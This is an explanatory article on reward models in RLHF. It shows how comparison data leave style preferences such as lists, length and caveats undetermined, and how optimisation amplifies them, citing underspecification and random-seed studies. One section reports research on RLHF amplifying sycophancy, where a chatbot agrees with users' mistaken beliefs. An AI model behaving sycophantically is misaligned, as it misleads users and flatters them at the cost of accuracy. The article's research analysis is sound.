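# Reward models and the style differences human raters never compared

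## How reward models learn from comparisons, and what raters never compare

A reward model is a machine-learning model that takes a prompt and a response and returns a single number meant to estimate how much people would like the response. Developers of chatbots and image generators use reward models because human judgement is slow and expensive. They pay raters for a limited number of judgements, fit a reward model to them, and use it to score as many new responses as they need. Raters usually make these judgements by comparing two responses to the same prompt and picking the better one.

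Raters can compare only the responses they are shown. If no pair includes both a bulleted list and a paragraph, the raters' choices contain no information about which of the two should score higher. The reward model still scores the list, because it returns a number for any text.

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is the usual name for the whole procedure. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, breaks it into three steps: train a language model that can follow a user's questions, collect human comparisons and fit a reward model to them, then optimise the language model against the reward model's scores. RLHF became widely known with the release of ChatGPT and is now one part of a longer process that also includes imitation of good answers and reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable results. Lambert describes RLHF as the part that is largely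 about style, so comparisons that leave out some style differences miss part of what developers use them for.

### From a rater's choice to an optimised policy

Suppose an assistant answers everyday questions, and its developers collect pairs of answers for raters to compare. Every answer happens to be a single paragraph of prose under a hundred words, with no headings or bullet points. When a user asks how to sleep better, both answers recommend a fixed bedtime and no late coffee, but the second adds that anyone with lasting trouble should see a doctor. The rater picks the second answer for that advice.

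To turn such choices into scores, developers usually assume the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952. Write r(x, A) for the score of answer A to prompt x. Then

P(rater prefers A to B) = σ(r(x, A) − r(x, B)), where σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−t)).

Equal scores give each answer a 50 per cent chance of being chosen, a gap of 1 gives the higher-scoring answer a 73 per cent chance, and a gap of 3 gives it 95 per cent. Training adjusts the reward model, which starts as an ordinary language model, to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. For each pair, it lowers −log σ(r(x, chosen) − r(x, rejected)). This quantity depends only on the difference between the two scores. As Zhao (2026) points out in *From Approximation to Emergence*, adding any constant to the scores of all answers to a prompt would therefore not change the predicted choices.

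Developers then test the reward model on pairs kept out of training. Held-out accuracy is the share of those pairs on which the model scores the rater's preferred answer higher. Reward models do better than the 50 per cent expected from random guessing but fall well short of 100, partly because raters' choices are noisy. In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) report accuracies of roughly 66 to 80 per cent on summaries of Reddit posts and 67 to 72 per cent on assistant dialogue, with larger models doing better.

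There are two common ways to put the scores to work on the generating model, or policy. Best-of-n leaves the policy as it is, samples n answers from it, and returns the one with the highest score. Reinforcement learning changes the policy itself. Left to maximise the score alone, it could collapse onto a few odd answers that the reward model happens to overrate, so developers subtract a penalty for moving away from a reference policy, usually the model as it stood before this stage. The policy π then maximises

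average reward − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref),

where the KL divergence measures how far the policy's probabilities have moved from the reference and β sets the price of moving. Zhao derives the ideal solution: the new probability of an answer is proportional to its old probability times e^(r/β). Halve β, and the same advantage in reward shifts the policy much further.

### Underspecification

The idea that a model can do well on test data and still behave arbitrarily on other data predates the worry about reward models. In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) call a training procedure underspecified when it can return many different models that do equally well on held-out data of the same kind. These models may behave very differently on other data, and nothing in the procedure selects the one a user would want.

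One of their examples is a system that grades photographs of the retina for diabetic eye disease. They trained it ten times, changing only the random numbers that initialised the last stage of training, and tested the ten versions on a type of camera that the training data did not include. Performance varied more between versions on the new camera than on the standard test. The new camera supplied only 287 photographs, against 3,712 in the standard test, but a statistical check made sampling noise an unlikely explanation (p = 0.007). In two versions they compared in detail, the relationship between the stated probabilities of disease and the actual rates was nearly the same on the four familiar cameras but differed on the new one.

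They distinguish this from a more familiar failure. Earlier researchers had found a skin-cancer classifier relying on the surgical ink that doctors draw around suspicious spots. Ink was correlated with cancer in the training images, so any model that fitted those images as well as possible would have used it. A misleading pattern like this should produce the same fault in every model trained on the data, whereas faults can differ between training runs when the data contain no pattern either way. Disagreement between identically trained reward models therefore points to underspecification, but agreement doesn't rule it out, because the models may all have inherited the same habit from their base model.

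### Four relations between a style and the raters' choices

Return to the assistant and its collection of short prose.

Suppose no answer in a comparison dataset uses bullet points, and the reward model adds some amount w to the score of any answer in list form. Both answers in every pair are prose, so w never affects the difference between their scores, and w = 2 and w = −2 fit the raters' choices equally well. *What's In My Human Feedback?* (Movva, Milli and colleagues, 2026) calls a preference "measurable" when the feature differs between the two responses in a pair, and distinguishes this from the preferences that raters go on to express. By that definition, a preference for or against bullet points is not measurable in this dataset.

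Real comparison datasets have such gaps because language models usually write the candidate answers and tend to write them alike. In *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025) sampled sets of four answers to everyday prompts from 21 language models. On average, only 15 per cent of the sets contained an answer leaning towards traditional values, and 30 per cent contained one leaning towards economic and physical security. They give the example of a user who writes about a loss. If the model never offers a religious consolation beside a secular one, no rater can choose between them. Asking a single model for four answers that "represent diverse values" raised the two figures to 60 and 53 per cent. The study measured values rather than formats, but raters are equally unable to compare an answer with a list to one without if no candidate answer contains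 a list.

Caveats, such as the advice to see a doctor, do vary within pairs. But suppose that whenever only one answer has a caveat, that answer is also longer, always by about twenty words, and raters pick it. Their choices don't show whether they wanted the caveat or the extra words. A reward model that gives all the credit to caution and one that gives it all to length predict the same choices. Their predictions differ only on a longer answer without a caveat, which the collection does not contain. Zhao makes the same point with a medical question, where the label shows that the cautious answer won but not how much the rater valued caution against concision.

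D'Amour and colleagues give a numerical example from epidemiology. Early in an epidemic, infections grow at a rate equal to the transmission rate minus the reciprocal of the average infection duration. Early case counts determine this difference but not the two values separately. A transmission rate of 0.5 a day with infections lasting 5 days gives a growth rate of 0.3 a day, and so does a transmission rate of 0.4 a day with infections lasting 10 days. In their simulation, two parameter settings fitted the early counts equally well but predicted peaks that differed by orders of magnitude.

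This dataset does not determine the weight on lists or how to divide credit between caveats and length. It does provide weak evidence about tone, because some pairs compare a warm answer with a brisk one, and the raters split. When 55 per cent of choices go to the warm answer, the best-fitting score gap is log(0.55/0.45), about 0.2, which means that tone barely matters.

Developers often reduce several raters' votes on a pair to the majority's choice, so a 3–2 split is recorded the same way as a 5–0 vote. In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) examined disagreements in two datasets by hand. They attributed 38 and 44 per cent of them, respectively, at least partly to verbosity, and 20 and 32 per cent at least partly to format. Their reward models gave split pairs score gaps much like those for pairs on which raters agreed. Even where most raters had called a tie, a Bradley–Terry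 model trained on majority labels gave its favoured answer a 66 per cent chance of winning on average, compared with 79 per cent where raters shared a clear preference.

Raters with no preference still have to choose a response, and their choices may not cancel out. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, found that raters' inconsistency in two datasets leaned in particular directions. Dropping the most inconsistent raters reversed the majority's verdict on harm for 18.6 per cent of prompts. Because these were judgements of harm, it is only a guess, though a plausible one, that choices about style lean in the same way.

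Finally, raters may favour something in the responses they compare, and the reward model may reproduce or exaggerate that preference, which is a learned bias. Suppose the assistant's raters prefer direct advice to a clarifying question. The reward model learns this correctly, but may then give low scores to clarifying questions even when the request is too vague to answer. Movva and colleagues find this preference for direct advice in a well-known dataset of assistant dialogue, and warn that a model trained on it may learn to avoid uncertainty altogether.

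They also find that on LMArena, a site where users vote between anonymous chatbots, headings, lists and bold type raise a response's predicted win rate by 19 points at equal length. LMArena users therefore clearly favour lists, while the value of lists is undetermined for the short-prose assistant. If a released reward model gives bullet points higher scores, that is not evidence of underspecification until one knows what its training pairs contained.

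It is not always clear which differences raters compared. Zhao describes raters who prefer detailed answers because the terse ones leave out important qualifications, and a reward model that learns to reward length. The raters preferred completeness. If completeness and length nearly always went together, the model has only a few unusual pairs from which to learn how much each one mattered.

### Why accuracy misses the gap and optimisation finds it

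Held-out pairs come from the same collection as the training pairs, so they lack the same kinds of comparison. Suppose three reward models for the assistant are identical except that w, the bonus for lists, is 2, 0 and −2. If no held-out pair compares a list with a paragraph, the three models make the same prediction on every pair and have the same accuracy. Ten times as many held-out pairs from that collection would not distinguish them. A comparison between a list and a paragraph would, but someone would have to think to ask for it. The same problem arises with caveats and length, where the missing pairs are those in which the longer answer has no caveat.

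The policy doesn't write only short prose, because it learned from a great deal of text with lists in it. Suppose it answers with a list 5 per cent of the time before optimisation, and that lists and prose would otherwise earn the same reward. With β = 1, Zhao's solution multiplies the odds of a list by e^w, so the three equally accurate reward models yield policies that write lists 28 per cent, 5 per cent and 0.7 per cent of the time. With β = 0.5, the figures become 74, 5 and 0.1 per cent. Best-of-n has a similar effect. Sixteen samples have a 56 per cent chance of including at least one list, and a large enough bonus will then give a list the highest score. These numbers are invented, but the mechanism doesn't depend on unusual assumptions.

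Selecting the highest-scoring answer also makes the problem worse, because an answer can score highest either by being good or by having a feature whose weight the data didn't determine and which happened to come out high. Eisenstein, Berant and colleagues report in *Reward Model Underspecification in Language Model Alignment* that best-of-n promotes outputs on which reward models are more likely to disagree. The KL penalty limits how far a policy can move toward such outputs, but it does so by keeping the policy close to the reference policy. That doesn't necessarily keep it close to the compared answers, which, as Eisenstein and colleagues note, generally came from another source.

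This doesn't establish that real reward models have large arbitrary preferences. The weights that the comparisons leave unfixed might all end up near zero, or the base model might supply the same sensible default every time. One empirical question is whether reward models that are equally accurate on the same comparisons differ on style. Another is whether, where they do differ, a policy takes on the preferences of the reward model that trained it, beyond the shift that any equally accurate one would have caused.

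## The mathematics of preferences that comparisons leave undetermined

Comparisons leave one ambiguity that is harmless with a single reward model. Adding a constant C(x) to all the scores for a prompt x doesn't change the predicted choices. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues prove in *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) that it doesn't change the ideal policy either, and best-of-n still returns the same answer because all n candidates gain the same amount. The constant matters only when someone combines several reward models. If each has its own C(x), the minimum or median of their scores isn't meaningful, so Eisenstein and colleagues add a small penalty during training that pushes the sum of the two scores in each pair towards zero.

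The short-prose assistant's undetermined list bonus w is different because it depends on the answer as well as the prompt. It changes how a list ranks against a paragraph, so a policy that can write both will respond to it.

### Ambiguity that survives infinite data

A reward function is partially identifiable when even unlimited data leave a set of candidates for it. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2023) gives a general test of whether this ambiguity matters. Let R* be the true reward, f(R*) everything that can be learned about it from the data, and g(R*) whatever developers intend to compute from it. With unlimited data, a learner finds some R′ for which f(R′) = f(R*). The ambiguity is harmless if every such R′ also gives g(R′) = g(R*). For a reward model, f(R*) is the set of choice probabilities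 on the compared pairs and g(R*) is the optimised policy. By this test, the ambiguity in the constant C(x) is harmless, but the ambiguity in the list bonus w is not, because changing w can change the optimised policy.

Whether undetermined preferences matter depends on how the inferred reward will be used. In *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2024) study rewards inferred from demonstrations rather than comparisons. They point out that someone who only wants to imitate the demonstrator doesn't need to recover the demonstrator's real preferences.

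Skalse and colleagues also work out exactly what comparisons reveal. In their setting, an agent moves from state to state, each step earns a reward, and a person compares complete runs. To apply this to a chatbot, treat the text so far as the state, the next word as the action and a whole answer as a run. They assume that choices follow the Bradley–Terry model and that the data give the exact choice probability for every pair of possible runs. The comparisons then fix the reward function up to two kinds of change:

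- Potential shaping moves reward between steps so that the total for every complete run changes by the same constant. In a chatbot, this could mean moving credit from the last word of an answer to the first.
- The rewards of steps that no run can reach may take any value.

The constant is the same for all runs because the comparisons include runs with different starting points. In RLHF, both answers in a comparison respond to the same prompt, so the constant can vary from prompt to prompt, as C(x) does.

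Neither change affects which policy is best in that environment. Skalse and colleagues conclude that noisy comparisons of this sort contain enough information to compute an optimal policy. Their result requires comparisons between all the runs an agent could produce, but the assistant's raters never judged a list, which its policy can write.

Their discussion of learning a reward in one environment and using it in another is a closer match. If the two environments have very different reachable states, they write, the learned reward will "mostly depend on the inductive bias of the learning algorithm". Inductive bias is whatever leads a training method to return one function rather than another when both fit the data equally well. They also prove that a change in how an environment responds to actions can leave the reward unconstrained wherever the change applies. That stronger result covers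 data such as expert demonstrations, but not noisy comparisons, which reveal more about the reward of each outcome. Even so, comparisons give no information about states that the compared runs could not reach.

Noise in raters' choices makes comparisons more informative. If raters always picked the better run, their choices would reveal only the order of the runs. If they sometimes err, and err more often on close calls, the frequency of their choices also reveals how much better one run is. The size of a reward matters in RLHF because doubling every reward has the same effect on the ideal policy as halving β. But how accurately reward sizes can be inferred depends on how well the assumed form of the noise matches the raters' actual errors.

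*Attention Limited Reward Learning* (2026) relaxes that assumption. It lets a choice depend on reward, on how closely the rater attends to the pair, and on what the rater picks by default. Any set of rewards can then fit the observed choices exactly, given suitable defaults. A larger reward model, a Bayesian prior or more comparisons of the same kind cannot alone remove this ambiguity. It affects even the pairs that raters compared, since raters who pick lists because they are skimming could make the same choices as raters who value lists.

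Even when choices follow the Bradley–Terry model perfectly, training guarantees correct predictions only for the kinds of pairs in the dataset. *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar, 2026) shows this by rewriting the training loss as a constant plus the average, over the compared pairs, of the KL divergence between the raters' choice probability and the model's. A pair that never occurs has no weight in this average, so the model's prediction for it doesn't affect the loss.

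They measure this with a quantity called connectivity. For any two reward functions that the model could represent, they divide the average squared disagreement on the compared pairs by the variance of the functions' difference on the answers where developers will use the model. Connectivity is the lowest value this ratio can take, and the bound on the reward model's error grows in proportion to 1/connectivity. For the short-prose assistant, reward functions with w = 2 and w = −2 agree on every compared pair but disagree about lists, so connectivity is zero and the bound is infinite.

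Recording how strongly raters prefer an answer may help when data are scarce, but it doesn't solve the problem of undetermined preferences. *ResponseRank* (2025), which proposes a method for learning from preference strength, notes that its scores are meaningful only between items or features connected by similar training comparisons.

### A feature that never varies within a pair

A small linear model shows what happens to the list bonus during training. Give each answer three features: correctness c, which is 1 or 0; length ℓ, in hundreds of words; and b, which is 1 for a list and 0 for prose. The reward is

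r = w_c·c + w_ℓ·ℓ + w_b·b.

For each pair, let d be the features of the chosen answer minus those of the rejected one. The loss is −log σ(w·d), where w now stands for all three weights together, and its gradient is

−σ(−w·d) · d.

Each step of gradient descent therefore adds a positive multiple of d to the weights. The multiple is large when the model ranks the pair wrongly and small when it already predicts the rater's choice with confidence. After any number of steps, the total change is a weighted sum of the within-pair differences, so it lies in their span. Every d has a zero in third place because neither answer is a list, so training leaves w_b unchanged.

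Suppose the chosen answer is correct and 80 words long, while the rejected one is wrong and 60 words long. Then d = (1, 0.2, 0). If the weights start at (0, 0, 0.5) and the step size is 1, the first step moves them to (0.5, 0.1, 0.5) and the second to about (0.87, 0.17, 0.5). Further training on short prose raises the first two weights and leaves the third at 0.5.

The same argument applies to any combination of features at right angles to all the within-pair differences d. *Leveraging Sparsity for Sample-Efficient Preference Learning* (2025) studies linear rewards on fixed features and measures the error in the weights with a semi-norm. If e is the error, its squared size is the average of (e·d)² over the training pairs. Unlike an ordinary distance, a semi-norm can be zero when the error isn't. An error of (0, 0, 4) has size zero here, so a reward model could have a provably tiny error by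 this measure and still be wrong by 4 points about every list.

In the linear case, Pukdee and colleagues show that connectivity is the smallest eigenvalue of a covariance matrix, which is roughly how much the data vary in the direction where they vary least. Connectivity is zero for the short-prose data. In real datasets with thousands of pairs, most directions have at least slight variation, but some have so little that training barely changes the model's weights along them.

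Pukdee and colleagues tested their account on this kind of model, a linear layer on fixed features from the language model Llama 3.1 8B. They trained it on 10,000 pairs from each of four preference datasets and tested every version on answers from one of them, UltraFeedback, with labels from another reward model.

| Training dataset | Connectivity to test answers (×10⁻⁴) | Average score gap | Accuracy (%) |
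|---|---|---|---|
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 0.85 | 10.5 | 74.8 |
| HH-RLHF | 3.30 | 10.8 | 74.0 |
| SHP | 15.14 | 8.8 | 78.4 |
| UltraFeedback | 8.96 | 11.3 | 82.2 |

The two datasets that emphasise safety had the lowest connectivity and the lowest accuracy, even though they produced larger score gaps than SHP. But four datasets is a small sample, and PKU-SafeRLHF slightly outperformed HH-RLHF with about a quarter of its connectivity. In the simulations, low connectivity reliably came with poor accuracy, but high connectivity did not guarantee good accuracy. This is expected of a worst-case measure, because the direction that the comparisons cover worst may not matter for the test answers.

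### Length and detail that always rise together

The assistant's data could not separate caveats from length, and data can fail to separate detail from length in the same way. In this invented dataset, one unit of length is twenty words and one unit of detail is one useful fact. Whenever one answer is k units longer than the other, it also contains k more useful facts. The score gap is then k times the sum of the weights on length and detail. Raters' choices can fix that sum, say at 1, but not how it is divided between the two weights.

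We see how much the split can matter by comparing an ordinary 40-word answer that has two useful facts with a padded 120-word answer that has none.

| Weight on length | Weight on detail | Ordinary answer | Padded answer | Predicted chance that a rater prefers the padded answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 12% |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 2 | 3 | 73% |
| 1 | 0 | 2 | 6 | 98% |

Weights outside this range would fit the comparisons too: −1 on length and 2 on detail also add up to 1.

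Plain gradient descent that starts from zero reaches the solution in the middle row. Every within-pair difference is a multiple of (1, 1), so the two weights stay equal as they grow. This equal split favours the padded answer, even though it sounds like a cautious compromise.

The compromise also depends on the units. Measuring length in tens of words instead makes the differences multiples of (2, 1), and gradient descent now ends at 0.4 for each ten words and 0.2 for each fact. Twenty words earn 0.8, and the predicted chance that a rater prefers the padded answer rises to 94 per cent, although the raters and the answers haven't changed. A language model's internal features have no natural units, so a feature that varies over a wider numerical range will tend to receive more of the credit.

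### How training a neural network differs

Developers don't usually train reward models with plain gradient descent on fixed features. Many use weight decay, for instance, which multiplies every weight by a number slightly below 1 at each step. Given enough time, it would shrink an unused list bonus to zero and split the credit between length and detail in the way that makes the weights smallest. But fine-tuning is often too short for this. With a step size of 10⁻⁵, a decay setting of 0.1 and 1,000 steps, an unused weight keeps 99.9 per cent of its starting value. In a neural network, decay also acts on the internal weights, and shrinking those does not necessarily shrink the preference for lists.

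Adaptive optimisers such as Adam divide each weight's step by the recent size of that weight's gradients. A weight whose gradient is always zero still doesn't move, so a list bonus stored in a single weight would remain. But the choice of optimiser can matter when an undetermined preference is spread over several weights. In the tens-of-words example, the gradient is (2, 1), but Adam moves both weights equally, and both end at one third. Twenty words then add two thirds of a point instead of 0.8, and the chance of preferring the padded answer falls from 94 to 88 per cent, even though neither training run contained that comparison.

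Trainable features make a bigger difference. When training updates the whole network, one step with step size η on one pair changes the score of some other answer z by approximately

η · σ(−gap) · ⟨∇r(z), ∇r(chosen) − ∇r(rejected)⟩,

where "gap" is the current score difference, the gradients are taken with respect to all the network's weights, and the angle brackets denote their inner product. In the linear model, ∇r(z) is just the feature vector of z, and a preference for lists never moves. In a network, lists and well-organised paragraphs may activate some of the same internal features. If raters prefer organised prose, training can then raise the score of lists as well.

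This may be sensible generalisation, since people who like organised prose might well like lists. But if they don't, no comparison in the loss would correct the change. The list bonus in a real reward model is therefore more likely to change as a side effect of training on prose than to stay at its starting value.

The leftover preference can also depend on how the reward model is initialized. A reward model often begins as a fine-tuned language model with a new linear layer on top, as Rafailov and colleagues describe. The language model already represents lists and paragraphs differently, because it learned to continue both. If the new layer starts with random weights, the initial score gap between a list and a paragraph is random too. If it starts at zero, all answers begin with equal scores, but the first updates set the layer's weights using differences between the internal representations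 of chosen and rejected answers. How much a list's representation overlaps with those differences depends on pretraining. Changing the random seed or the base model can therefore change the leftover preference, and researchers have tested each separately.

Standard error estimates can miss this. Some methods optimise a policy against the worst reward in a calculated range of uncertainty. Eisenstein and colleagues note that this range covers only uncertainty from the limited number of preference pairs, not uncertainty in the representations that the reward model inherited from pretraining.

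### How a leftover preference changes the policy

Zhao's formula for the ideal policy takes only a few lines to derive. For one prompt, the KL-penalised objective is

J(π) = Σ π(y)·r(y) − β Σ π(y)·log(π(y)/π_ref(y)),

where the sums run over all possible answers y. Now define a new policy by reweighting the reference policy:

π*(y) = π_ref(y)·e^(r(y)/β) / Z, where Z = Σ π_ref(y)·e^(r(y)/β).

The number Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. Taking logarithms gives r(y) = β·log(π*(y)/π_ref(y)) + β·log Z. Substituting this into the objective leaves

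J(π) = β·log Z − β·KL(π ‖ π*).

The first term doesn't depend on π. The KL divergence is never negative and equals zero only when the two policies match, so π* is the best policy. Rafailov and colleagues use this solution, which they credit to earlier work.

The two ambiguities affect the formula differently. A prompt constant C(x) multiplies every term, including those in Z, by e^(C(x)/β), so it cancels. A list bonus w doesn't cancel, because it multiplies only the terms for lists by e^(w/β).

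Suppose the reference policy writes lists 8 per cent of the time, lists and prose otherwise earn the same rewards, and β = 0.2. A reward bonus of 0.5 for lists then multiplies the odds of a list by e^2.5, or about 12.

| Reward model and method | Share of answers that are lists |
|---|---|
| Reference policy | 8% |
| Leftover bonus of 0.5, reinforcement learning | about 51% |
| Leftover penalty of 0.5, reinforcement learning | about 0.7% |
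| Any leftover bonus, best-of-16 | about 74% |

These figures are calculated, not measured. The bonus of 0.5 is mild. Under the Bradley–Terry model, it means that 62 per cent of raters would choose a list over an equally good paragraph. The KL penalty does not prevent the change, because moving from 8 to 51 per cent lists raises the average reward by about 0.22 and the penalty by only about 0.13.

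The best-of-16 figure assumes that all sixteen candidates are equally good apart from format. With any bonus for lists, however small, a list is then selected whenever at least one appears, which happens with probability 1 − 0.92¹⁶. With any penalty, a list is selected only if all sixteen candidates are lists.

Real answers differ in quality, which weakens the effect of a format bonus under best-of-n. If the rest of the reward is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, independent of format, a bonus of 0.5 raises the share of lists under best-of-16 to only about 16 per cent. The formula for reinforcement learning still gives 51 per cent, because the variation in quality affects lists and prose equally. But the ideal policy would then favour answers about five standard deviations above the reference average. An actual training run is unlikely to find many such answers, so the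 formula may overstate what training achieves.

When raters split almost evenly, m comparisons between a list and a prose answer estimate the weight w with a standard error of roughly 2/√m. Ten such mixed pairs in a dataset of 10,000 give a standard error of 0.63. At β = 0.2, an error of that size would move the share of lists from 8 per cent up to about 67 per cent or down to 0.4 per cent. With 400 mixed pairs, the standard error falls to 0.1 and the range narrows to between 5 and 12.5 per cent. This calculation assumes that the lists and the prose don't differ systematically in any other way, which is rarely guaranteed for the answers raters compare. Still, a few hundred well-chosen mixed pairs could improve the estimate of w more than any number of additional prose comparisons.

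Some developers skip the separate reward model. Direct preference optimisation, proposed by Rafailov and colleagues, reverses the formula to treat β·log(π(y)/π_ref(y)) as the reward, then trains the policy directly on the comparisons. The policy starts out equal to the reference policy, so this implicit reward is initially zero for every answer, including lists. That is a more neutral start than a random linear layer. But even if the comparisons contain no lists, training can change how often the policy writes them, because lists and prose share weights, and the data don't determine the size of that change.

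### When optimisation amplifies a difference in reward

The list example assumes that format shifts every score by the same amount, but a neural reward model will raise the scores of some lists and lower those of others. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) gives a more general account. The paper is about sycophancy, a chatbot's tendency to agree with a user's mistaken belief, but the first half of its theory takes the reward as given and applies to any feature of an answer.

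Let g(y) be 1 if an answer has the feature and 0 otherwise, and let p be the share of reference answers that have it. Write m₁ for the average of e^(r/β) among reference answers with the feature and m₀ for the average among those without. Optimisation changes the feature's frequency by exactly

p(1 − p)(m₁ − m₀) / Z.

In the worked case, p = 0.08, m₁ = e^2.5 ≈ 12.2, m₀ = 1 and Z ≈ 1.89. The probability of a list rises by 0.43, from 8 to 51 per cent, as before. The change also depends on the reference policy through the factor p(1 − p), which is zero if that policy never writes lists or always does, so no reward can change how often lists appear in those cases.

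When β is large, optimisation is weak, and the direction of the change depends only on which group has the higher average reward. With stronger optimisation, a few extreme scores can reverse it. Suppose 99 per cent of lists score 0.1 below prose and the remaining 1 per cent score 2 points above. Lists score lower on average, and at β = 1 their share falls slightly, from 8 to 7.8 per cent. At β = 0.2 their share rises to 95 per cent, almost entirely made up of the rare high scorers. A developer who compared the average scores would have predicted a fall.

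Best-of-n follows a similar rule, in which the change depends on the covariance between the feature and a power of each answer's rank by reward. As n grows, the highest-ranked answers count for more.

The second half of the theory explains where a gap in average reward comes from. Shapira and colleagues show that only mixed pairs, which set an agreeing answer against a correcting one, can create it. If choices follow the Bradley–Terry model, the gap favours agreement exactly when the average log-odds of choosing agreement across mixed pairs is positive. The gap can therefore favour correction even when raters choose agreement more often. For example, if raters choose agreement 60 per cent of the time in nine of ten equally common kinds of mixed pair, but only 1 per cent of the time in the tenth, the average log-odds is slightly negative.

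For sycophancy, the analysis describes a learned bias, because raters compared sycophantic answers with non-sycophantic ones and tended to prefer one kind. It assumes that the choice probabilities for all pairs are known and that the reward function can assign any score to any answer. Without comparisons between lists and paragraphs, such a function could raise or lower the scores of all lists by the same amount and fit the data equally well. The score gap between lists and paragraphs would then be undetermined, not necessarily zero. In a neural network, comparisons between two paragraphs can still change this gap, because the network uses shared features to score both styles.

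Shapira and colleagues tested the amplification step on factual questions to which they had added a user's wrong belief. For each prompt, they instructed a model to write 64 answers that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake, then scored them with public reward models. Agreement had the higher average score on roughly 30 to 40 per cent of prompts, though this share may not hold for answers a policy writes without such instructions. Under best-of-n, sycophancy increased with n on those prompts and decreased on the others, even though the best-of-n answers came from a different model.

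They also derive the smallest correction that would stop the increase, which subtracts λ from the reward of every answer with the feature, where λ = β·log(m₁/m₀) if that number is positive and zero otherwise. In the worked case λ is 0.5, which removes the list bonus exactly and returns lists to 8 per cent. When the leftover preference is a penalty, λ is zero and lists still fall to 0.7 per cent, because the constraint rules out only increases. The correction requires a reliable detector for the feature, so developers can correct only preferences that someone has already thought to look for.

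## Experiments that change only the random seed

A random seed is a number that starts a computer's sequence of pseudo-random choices. In training, it sets the initial weights and the order of the data, and it is unrelated to what raters prefer. If two reward models are trained on the same comparisons and differ only in their seeds, any difference in how they rank responses comes from something that the comparisons, or the amount of training, did not determine.

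Eisenstein and colleagues ran the most thorough experiment of this kind. It is early work, published in 2023 and revised in 2024, and its models were small even then. The team trained T5, a Google language model, from scratch five times at each of three sizes (220 million, 770 million and 3 billion parameters). The five runs used the same architecture, the same collection of web text and the same task, filling in missing stretches of text. Only the pretraining seed changed, which determined the initial weights and which text each run saw, since no run got through the whole collection. They then fine-tuned each of the five base models five times with different fine-tuning seeds, producing 25 reward models per task at each size.

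There were three tasks:

- TL;DR: the policy summarises a Reddit post, and the reward models learn from raters' comparisons of summaries.
- Helpfulness: the policy writes an assistant's next turn in a conversation. The reward models learn from half of a dataset of 44,000 comparisons between replies by a 52-billion-parameter model.
- XSum/NLI: the policy summarises a news article without contradicting it. These reward models learn from labelled examples of whether one text follows from another, not from comparisons, so this task reveals less about what raters leave undetermined.

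The 25 reward models for each task and size were almost equally accurate on held-out data. The ± figures are standard deviations across the 25 models.

| Size of reward model | TL;DR (%) | Helpfulness (%) | XSum/NLI (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 220 million | 65.8 ± 0.3 | 66.7 ± 0.7 | 86.7 ± 0.9 |
| 770 million | 69.3 ± 0.7 | 68.5 ± 0.4 | 88.3 ± 1.2 |
| 3 billion | 71.4 ± 0.8 | 69.2 ± 0.6 | 91.3 ± 0.5 |

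Models with similar accuracy can judge pairs differently. Two models that each rank 70 per cent of pairs correctly could disagree on as many as 60 per cent of them if they made their mistakes on different pairs. A developer who saw only the accuracies would have no reason to prefer one of the 25 models to another, but the models might disagree often even on the kinds of pairs that raters compared.

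### Disagreement over the best answer

Best-of-n is a clean way to compare reward models because the reward model picks the answer directly, with no further training. Eisenstein and colleagues sampled up to 64 summaries for each post, or up to 32 replies for each conversation, and used one reward model to pick the best. They then scored that pick with the other reward models.

With the 3-billion-parameter models on TL;DR, an average summary scored 0.67. The best of 64 scored 2.88 under the reward model that picked it, 2.63 under reward models with the same pretraining seed, and 2.35 under those with a different one. We should expect the first of these three scores to be the highest, because picking the top-scoring summary favours any that the reward model overrates. The size of the drop is therefore more informative than the fact that there is one.

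Suppose each reward model's score for an answer is the sum of three independent, normally distributed parts. One is common to all 25 models, one depends on the pretraining seed, and one depends on the fine-tuning seed. When one model picks its favourite, a second model's score for that answer rises by only a fraction of the first model's gain. On average, this fraction is the share of the variance that the two models have in common. Here the picker's gain is 2.88 − 0.67 = 2.21, and the gain according to models with other pretraining seeds is 2.35 − 0.67 = 1.68, so the common part is 76 per cent. The same calculation at the largest n for each task and size gives this breakdown:

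| Task and size | Common to all seeds | Pretraining seed | Fine-tuning seed |
|---|---|---|---|
| TL;DR, 220 million | 80% | 15% | 6% |
| TL;DR, 770 million | 74% | 19% | 8% |
| TL;DR, 3 billion | 76% | 13% | 11% |
| Helpfulness, 220 million | 78% | 14% | 8% |
| Helpfulness, 770 million | 79% | 11% | 10% |
| Helpfulness, 3 billion | 81% | 8% | 11% |

These percentages follow from the published average scores and the assumptions above; the paper doesn't report them. As a check, two normally distributed scores with a correlation of 0.76 should agree on the better of two answers 77 per cent of the time, close to the 78 per cent measured for the 3-billion-parameter models on TL;DR.

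Most of what these reward models prefer, at least among answers from an ordinary policy, does not depend on the seed, which accounts for about a fifth to a quarter of the variance. Eisenstein and colleagues emphasise the pretraining seed, and they are right that its effect persists in the larger models. This fits the linear picture of reward modelling, in which the leftover preference depends on the features that the base model supplies, because reward models with the same pretraining seed start from the same features. But the fine-tuning seed's share grows with model size on both tasks, although three sizes are too few to extrapolate from. At 3 billion parameters, it is close to the pretraining seed's share on TL;DR and larger on Helpfulness.

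A quarter of the variance is enough to change most of the winning answers. When reward models with different pretraining seeds each picked the best of 16 answers, they chose the same one 39 to 45 per cent of the time, depending on the task and size. Those with the same pretraining seed agreed 55 to 70 per cent of the time, and random picks would agree 6 per cent of the time. Some of these disagreements must be between answers of nearly equal quality, where a tiny difference in score decides the pick. Still, if the developers of a best-of-16 system had pretrained the reward model's base with another seed, a user would see a different answer more than half the time. The paper doesn't report whether the picks differed in length or format.

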